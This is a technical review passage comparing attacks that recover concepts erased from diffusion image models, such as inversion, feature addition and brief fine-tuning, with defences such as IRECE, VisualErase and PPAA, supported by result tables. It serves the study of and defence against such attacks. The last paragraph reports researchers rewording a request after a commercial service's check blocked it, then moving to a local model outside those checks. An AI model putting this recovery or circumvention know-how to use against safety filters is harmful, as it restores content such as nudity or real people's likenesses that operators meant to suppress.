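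*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* tested whether features that still responded after erasure could restore the concept when added back. Under the first block-selection rule, they did so in 4% of cases on average, compared with 22% for features that erasure had weakened and 2% for random features. The features that remained detectable could therefore rarely make the concept appear.

The weakened features show the opposite pattern. In the original model, they separated prompts with the concept from prompts without it fairly well, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the erased models, they scored only 0.55, yet adding them from outside often brought the concept back. Evidently, the later layers can still respond to a signal that the erased models no longer produce.

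*An Illusion of Unlearning?*, which studies unlearning more generally, finds that many methods appear successful mainly because the last layer's features no longer align with the classifier that uses them.

### What the added features supply

The direction v comes from a model that can draw cats, so some of what the test appears to recover may come from the direction itself. To check this, the researchers added an earlier version of the cat direction for ESD-x while the prompt asked for a dog. A detector found a cat in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 for random features. With truck prompts, it found a cat in 5 of 40. The direction can therefore produce a cat even when the prompt asks for something else.

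In an earlier set of 72 tests, every successful recovery used a strength α of at least 8, meaning the program added at least eight times the average difference the features had shown in the original model. That average includes places where no cat appears, which may partly explain why such large values were needed.

However, v is the same at every location, so it contains no layout. The erased model has to arrange the cat itself, and sometimes it fails, producing pictures that are full of fur but contain no cat. Under the second block-selection rule, bicycle frames covered so much of the image that the person named in the prompt appeared in only 1% of the pictures, compared with 99–100% before the intervention. When the researchers added "a pointillist painting" to the style detector's options, the success rate for Seurat's style on ESD-x fell from 94% to 19%.

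In the study's controls, random features and another concept's features both had little effect, which shows that the choice of direction matters. But every model that received the cat direction had been trained on cats. A model never trained on them might also respond to a direction that means "small furry animal", by using what it learned about dogs and foxes.

That control would be hard to run. Two networks trained separately develop different internal coordinates, so a direction taken from one has no meaning in the other. It might be possible to branch two models from the same early checkpoint and train only one of them on cats, but nobody has done this for erasure.

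### A few minutes of further training

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used two methods to retrain models from which ESD or UCE had erased ten objects and five artistic styles. Reverse-guided training reverses ESD's target to reward the concept, and DreamBooth teaches a model to link a new word to a few example pictures. Each method ran for a few hundred steps, and in a timing test both finished in under seven minutes on one graphics card.

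The table shows how often a standard classifier recognised the object, in per cent, averaged over the ten objects.

| Eraser | Original model | After erasure | After reverse-guided training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

(One passage of the paper gives 59.03% for UCE after reverse-guided training, but the results for the ten objects average 48.8%.)

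Liu and Zhang conclude that both erasers suppress concepts without removing them. But DreamBooth is designed to teach models things they have never seen, such as a user's own dog, so a model can pass this test by learning the object again from the examples. Some scores rose above the original model's. The score for chain saws was 77.25% before erasure and 98.5% after UCE and DreamBooth. For Caravaggio's style, the match between pictures and text rose from 0.226 in the original model to 0.971 after ESD and DreamBooth, an increase that is hard to explain as the return of what ESD had removed.

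Reverse-guided training needs no example pictures, but it does need a target for the noise prediction:

target = ε_anchor + γ · (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

The anchor is a broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building" for churches, and γ sets the strength. The paper's notation suggests that the original model computes this target, but a later passage suggests that the erased model does.

The earlier ESD illustration helps to show which model supplied the target. The empty prompt gave 0.2, and "church" gave 0.8 before erasure and −0.4 after. Suppose the anchor gives 0.6 and γ = 1. The original model's target is 0.6 + (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2, which strengthens churches. The erased model's target is 0.6 + (−0.4 − 0.2) = 0, which would steer the word "church" away from them. Since churches returned in 74.5% of the ESD model's pictures, the original model probably supplied the target. In that case, the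 original model acted as a teacher, and a model that had never learned churches could have learned something from it too.

### Recovery or new learning

A tester could separate the two by giving the same brief training to an erased model and to a similar model never trained on the concept. If the erased model learned the concept much faster, the difference in speed would measure how much of it the model had retained. Liu and Zhang did not make this comparison.

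Their results contain a rough substitute. Only 6.75% of the original model's cassette players passed the classifier, so by this measure the model could barely generate them. After retraining, the four scores ranged from 2.75% to 9.75%. If a few minutes of training could easily teach a new object, DreamBooth should have raised these scores much further. This is modest evidence that the other objects came back because something of them remained in the models. It covers only one object, though, and the classifier may confuse cassette players with other electronics.

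A better experiment leaves the erased concept out of the further training. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate test, they erased automobiles, ships and birds and trained on other objects. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared, in per cent. SDD trains the model to treat the concept's prompt like an empty one.

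| Eraser | Celebrities, before training | Celebrities, after | Objects, before training | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

After training on pictures of other people, EraseDiff's model went from drawing none of the erased celebrities to drawing them correctly in 69.3% of pictures. A model can't learn one person's face from pictures of others, so the faces must have come almost entirely from what remained in its weights. This is stronger evidence of specific residual knowledge than any reconstruction, and a control model never trained on those faces is hardly necessary. The object results are less clear, because training on pictures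 of trucks could help a model draw cars again.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) also report in *The Illusion of Unlearning* that erased concepts return after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning prompts are general or unrelated.

### Agreement and disagreement with the inversion studies

The test results conflict most for UCE. When Weng and colleagues gave the UCE model surrogate noise and an empty prompt, it still reproduced nearly all the erased objects. Adding features also worked more often on UCE than on ESD. But training the UCE model on unrelated pictures brought back almost nothing.

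The likely reason is that UCE changes the information the rest of the network receives from a celebrity's name. Training on other celebrities does little to reverse this change, so the face can remain in the weights even though the name no longer produces it. A developer who tested UCE only by fine-tuning the edited model on unrelated pictures would wrongly conclude that the face had been removed from the weights.

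Surrogate noise worked much less well on ESD than on UCE, but further training on unrelated data undid ESD's erasure almost completely. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that, in a simplified linear model, some of the concept must return whenever the weight changes from further training overlap with the part of the model that the erasure altered. ESD's many small changes may be easier to reverse in this way than UCE's edit to a few matrices.

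Both kinds of evidence suggest that EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn did not fully remove the concepts they targeted. TINA+ reproduced most of the objects from their models, and unrelated training restored most of the faces. Text attacks had recovered very little from some of these models, so resistance to text attacks did not show that the concept was gone.

The methods again gave different results for Van Gogh's style. Adding features did not recover it from any of the three erasers tested, with at most 15% of pictures passing. On ESD-x, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* also tried TINA, which succeeded 75% of the time, and learned embeddings, which succeeded every time. Xiang and colleagues had found that learned embeddings succeeded only 8% of the time against ESD, so results evidently depend heavily on the choice of detector and embedding. Even copying the original model's full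 activations into the three blocks chosen by the first rule failed to restore the style, so the feature probe was probably acting in the wrong place, and its failure is weak evidence about whether the model had kept the style.

None of these feature or relearning results covers STEREO, which resisted TINA+ better than the other erasers, or Gradient Ascent, which resisted most of Lu and colleagues' probes. Training their models on pictures of other celebrities would test both methods without reintroducing the faces that were supposed to have been erased.

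## Defences that act on the image as it forms

A defence against inversion has to work when the prompt is empty. Two recent proposals attempt this. IRECE overwrites part of the latent while an erased model generates an image, and VisualErase trains the model's predictions for both the empty prompt and the concept's prompt.

### Overwriting part of the latent

Weng and colleagues proposed IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure) together with their benchmark. It changes no weights. Suppose an attacker gives an erased model the starting noise recovered from a picture of a dog. The model runs roughly the first ten of 50 denoising steps as usual. The program then runs a denoising network on the latent with the prompt "dog" and records how strongly each location attends to that prompt. It enlarges the attention maps from all the cross-attention layers to the same size,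 adds them up, and marks the locations where the total reaches a threshold of 0.4. At those locations, it replaces the latent with fresh random noise, n:

z_t ← (1 − M) · z_t + M · n

M is 1 at the marked locations and 0 elsewhere. The erased model then completes the remaining steps with the user's prompt, which may be empty.

In Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, a_t is about 0.04 at this point, so the latent is mostly noise but may already contain a faint layout of the picture. IRECE deletes the dog's part of that layout. Intervening earlier disrupts the structure of the whole picture, and intervening later leaves too few steps to fill the gap cleanly. A low threshold can also remove things near the dog, while a high one can leave traces of it.

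The table shows how often the concept appeared, in per cent, when the attacker used recovered noise and an empty prompt. It also includes the rates for plain prompts and random noise for comparison.

| Eraser | Plain prompts | White-box noise | White-box noise, with IRECE | Surrogate noise | Surrogate noise, with IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 92.9 | 35.1 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 94.9 | 54.4 | 95.2 | 54.7 |
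| Receler | 15.0 | 94.4 | 42.2 | 79.0 | 37.9 |

These reductions are large, but the attack with white-box noise still succeeds in between a third and just over half of cases. Every rate remains above the one for plain prompts, and for UCE it is about three times as high, although Weng and colleagues write that IRECE "consistently restores robustness". The results also vary between classes. With white-box noise, the ESD model still produced trucks in 9.3% of pictures and automobiles in 62.7%, and the UCE model produced automobiles in 82.0%.

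The concept may return because the erased model has to fill the gap itself. If the rest of the latent contains a road and a kerb, the model is likely to put a car there, and an empty prompt does not make that less likely. This would explain why UCE has the highest rates with IRECE and ESD the lowest, since UCE seems to have changed unconditional generation least.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from finding the right region, because overwriting any large part of the latent would probably spoil some copies. Overwriting a random region of the same size would be a useful control, but Weng and colleagues don't report one. They support their claim about image quality only with example pictures.

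### Finding the dog

The program needs a model that can locate the dog before it can overwrite it. In the main text and diagram of *M-ErasureBench*, the original, unerased model supplies the attention maps. The more specific algorithm in Weng and colleagues' supplement takes the maps from the erased model in white-box tests and from the original model in surrogate tests. The white-box results in the table therefore depend on the erased model's response to the concept's name.

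For UCE, the choice of model made almost no difference (54.4% against 54.7%). The two tests probably used very similar starting noises, because UCE barely changes the model's behaviour without text. So either the edited model can still locate a dog from the word "dog", or the mask doesn't depend much on the word. The first possibility would be another sign that UCE leaves knowledge of the concept in place.

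A more thorough eraser might leave the model unable to find the dog. The operator could then make the maps with an unerased copy, but would have to keep and run the model that the erasure was meant to replace. The program also needs the name of every concept it should look for.

IRECE suits a company that runs the sampler on its own servers. People who have the weights can leave the module out, as users of the first version of Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter.

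### Training the empty prompt as well

In October 2026, largely the same group that had developed TINA+ released a defence that changes the model's weights. *VISUALERASE* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and the other edited to remove the concept but keep the scene. For Van Gogh's style, the group took 100 pictures and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make ten realistic versions of each, guided by the outlines and depth of the original.

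Let z_src be the clean latent of the Van Gogh picture and z_ref that of its realistic counterpart. Training adds noise to the Van Gogh in the usual way:

z_t = √a_t · z_src + √(1 − a_t) · ε

An ordinary model would learn to predict ε, which leads back to the Van Gogh. VisualErase instead calculates which prediction would make the sampler's estimate of the clean latent equal to z_ref:

target = (z_t − √a_t · z_ref) / √(1 − a_t)

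Substituting the first formula into the second gives

target = ε + √(a_t/(1 − a_t)) · (z_src − z_ref)

The model learns to remove the difference between the two pictures as if it were extra noise. Where the pictures match, the training target is unchanged.

Suppose a latent is a single number, with a_t = 0.36, z_src = 1.0, z_ref = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. The noisy latent is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the target is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.1. If the model predicts 1.1, the sampler's estimate of the clean latent is (1.0 − 0.8 × 1.1) / 0.6 = 0.2, the value of the counterpart z_ref.

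The model receives each noisy latent twice, once with the picture's prompt c and once with the empty prompt, and the target is the same both times. Xiang and colleagues call these the conditional and unconditional branches. A third term is meant to protect everything else. With the settings for Van Gogh, the loss is

L = ½ ‖ε_new(z_t, c) − target‖² + ½ ‖ε_new(z_t, empty) − target‖² + ‖ε_new(y_t, r) − ε_old(y_t, r)‖²

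Here y_t is the counterpart with noise added, and r is either c or the empty prompt, chosen at random. The last term keeps the new model's predictions for realistic pictures close to the original model's.

ESD's loss has nothing like the second term. If training succeeds, a noisy Van Gogh painting denoised without a prompt should become a realistic picture of the same scene. Classifier-free guidance should make no difference in this case, because the conditional and unconditional predictions are equal.

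### What the empty-prompt term changes

Xiang and colleagues trained versions of the model without some of these terms and attacked each with TINA+. On the unerased model, TINA+ succeeded 76% of the time, and the FID was 14.0.

| Terms in the loss | TINA+ success on Van Gogh, % | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Picture's prompt only | 66 | 16.0 |
| Empty prompt only | 2 | 25.3 |
| Both prompts | 0 | 22.0 |
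| Both prompts and the protective term | 0 | 14.7 |

The first two versions used the same picture pairs and target, and differed only in whether the model received a prompt. Training with the picture's prompt left TINA+ almost as successful as before, while training with the empty prompt nearly stopped it. This difference is the most direct experimental support for the argument that a loss defined only on prompts can leave unconditional generation largely intact.

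The 76% for the unerased model is also a ceiling that the papers on TINA and TINA+ did not report. TINA+ scored 72% against RECE and 74% against SPM, both within two pictures of that ceiling, so by this measure it recovered Van Gogh's style from those models almost completely.

The defence's success also depends on which weights the training can change. When Xiang and colleagues used the full loss but trained only the cross-attention key and value matrices, the ones UCE edits, TINA+ still succeeded 46% of the time. Training only the self-attention layers, which relate image regions to one another, reduced TINA+'s success rate to zero but let UnlearnDiffAtk succeed 6% of the time. The final version for styles and celebrities trains both kinds of layer.

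### How strong the results are

Against the full method, all six text attacks and TINA+ had a 0% success rate on Van Gogh, with 50 cases in the TINA+ test. On one celebrity, no attack's success rate exceeded 8%, and TINA+ succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 94% against STEREO. Xiang and colleagues inspected the eight pictures that three of the text attacks produced and judged that all eight were face detector errors. Their explanation doesn't cover the three pictures that TINA+ produced.

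The nudity results depend much more on how the researchers count successes. Under a strict rule that combines several automatic checks, TINA+ succeeded 0% of the time against VisualErase and 47.5% against STEREO. Under the usual detector alone, the rates were 19.5% and 97.5%. The strict rule avoids many false alarms, but it missed four of the 19 positive pictures in the set that Xiang and colleagues used to choose its thresholds. Even against the unerased model, TINA+ succeeds only 42.4% of the time under this rule, much less than under the usual detector.

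With the usual detector, UnlearnDiffAtk appears to succeed more often against VisualErase (30.5%) than against STEREO (25.4%), but the test sets again seem to differ in size. Both rates are consistent with 36 successes, out of 118 cases for VisualErase and 142 for STEREO.

The VisualErase experiments do not include an untrained-network control. They rely on TINA+, an attack that Xiang and colleagues designed to fail on such a network. This makes a successful attack more meaningful, but VisualErase's main result is that the attack fails, as it would on an untrained network. The attack scores 76% on the unerased model, so it works when the style is available. The FID of 14.7 makes it unlikely that the erased model has simply lost its general ability to remove noise.

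Neither figure shows that the knowledge is gone. TINA+ starts by adding a little noise to a picture of the concept, and VisualErase trains the model on latents made in the same way. The model might redirect those latents but still be able to produce the style from others. CCE's failure counts against this explanation, because CCE generates from random starting noise. Xiang and colleagues don't report two tests that would be more informative: training the VisualErase model on unrelated pictures to see whether Van Gogh's style returns, and giving it noise that the original model recovered.

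They also report no success rates for everyday objects. After erasing tench, they show pictures with no recognisable tench, but they found that the classifier often labels other fish, blurred objects and even fishing scenes as tench. If the earlier inversion studies used a similar classifier, some of their reported successes for tench were probably false.

### Why deeper erasure can damage other pictures

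Training the empty prompt risks altering other buildings, because they share walls, towers and windows with churches. Training only the word "church" largely avoids this risk, since the word helps determine when the network applies the change. With an empty prompt, the network has only the latent to go on, and early in generation a faint tower beside a long roof could become either a church or a town hall.

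Suppose the original model predicts 0.5 for such a latent, while VisualErase's target is 1.1 if the latent came from a church. If the protective pictures include town halls, the protective term at the end of the loss pulls the prediction back towards 0.5. For the empty prompt, the two terms have equal weight on average, because the protective term uses that prompt only half the time. If churches and town halls are equally common among the training latents, the squared error is smallest at the midpoint, 0.8. The model then redirects churches only partly and no longer draws town halls exactly as it did before. If the protective pictures contain no town halls, no term keeps the prediction near 0.5, and town halls may change along with churches. The conflict eases later in generation, when the network can tell the two buildings apart.

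This example is hypothetical, but related problems appear in practice. *EMMA* (2026), a benchmark that tested five erasers, found that erased models often failed to generate other concepts that looked like the erased one. According to *SDErasure*, erasers that fine-tune the model clearly reduce quality on unrelated concepts. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between erasing with text alone, which often fails to suppress a concept fully, and simple methods guided by images, which may remove unrelated content.

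VisualErase reports only part of this damage. On everyday captions, erasure raised FID from 14.0 to 22.0 without the protective term and to 14.7 with it. Xiang and colleagues did not measure how well the erased model could still imitate other painters.

This gap is important for Van Gogh because each training pair consists of a painting and a realistic version of it, and the protective term uses only the realistic versions. The loss therefore does not require the model to keep Monet's style. A model that had learned to turn all paintings into photographs would pass the TINA+ test and might still score well on everyday captions. The protective term probably works better for celebrities, because the edited pictures show other people's faces, but Xiang and colleagues did not test other celebrities either.

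### An eraser that protects the empty prompt

*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, October 2026) makes the opposite choice, aiming mainly to spare related concepts. Its method, PPAA, changes only the cross-attention key and value matrices, and its loss includes a term that keeps the model's predictions for pure noise and an empty prompt close to the original ones.

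PPAA compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose the target is "church" and the user picks "building" as a broader anchor. The "push" part of the loss makes the new output for "church" less similar to the old one, until the similarity falls below a chosen limit. The "pull" part keeps it from moving too far from "building":

similarity(new church, old building) / similarity(old church, old building) ≥ 0.40

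If the two words' outputs had a similarity of 0.6 before the edit, it should stay at 0.24 or more afterwards. The limit is a proportion because some targets start much closer to their anchors than others. Each part stops contributing to the loss once the output meets its limit, which should prevent the edit from going further than necessary.

Chatthee and colleagues tested PPAA against attacks on only one concept, nudity. It did not withstand UnlearnDiffAtk, which succeeded 83% of the time against PPAA, 92% against ESD and UCE, and 8% against STEREO. PPAA resisted learned embeddings much better. CCE succeeded 20% of the time against PPAA, 69% against ESD, 79% against UCE and 4% against STEREO.

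They also ran Lu and colleagues' probe that adds noise during generation. They describe PPAA as resistant to it but show only example pictures and give no success rate. The paper mentions the inpainting and diffusion completion probes but reports results for neither, and it includes no inversion test. Inversion would probably work on PPAA, because the method deliberately preserves part of the model's response to an empty prompt. It also changes the same matrices as VisualErase, where changing them was not enough even with an empty-prompt term in the loss.

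PPAA does much less damage to other pictures than the more robust methods. Chatthee and colleagues measured this with CMMD, which compares an erased model's pictures with those the original model generates from the same captions. Lower scores mean a closer match. With nudity erased, PPAA scored 1.43, UCE 4.05, ESD 13.94 and STEREO 139.47. In tests on celebrities and artistic styles, they also checked 50 related people or styles, and concluded that preserving these remains an unsolved problem for existing erasers.

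STEREO's CMMD suggests that a model's FID can stay almost constant while its images change a lot. In Xiang and colleagues' nudity test, STEREO's FID was 15.7, not far above the original model's 14.0, and VisualErase's was 15.5. The two studies trained or downloaded their STEREO models separately, so the scores may not describe exactly the same weights. VisualErase has no published CMMD score, so its low FID doesn't show that it avoided the kind of damage that CMMD detected in STEREO.

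### Filtering the data or checking the picture

Developers can also act before training or after generation. Weng and colleagues reject retraining on filtered data because of its cost and its effect on quality, and they did not test whether a model retrained this way resists inversion.

A check on the finished image doesn't depend on the prompt or starting noise that produced it. Xiang and colleagues encountered such a check in September 2026, when they tried to use a commercial GPT-based image service to replace a celebrity's face for their training pairs. The service blocked their first request at the output check and a reworded request at the input check, even though they were trying to remove the person's likeness, which is also the purpose of erasure. They instead edited the faces with a model on their own computers, where the service's checks did not apply.
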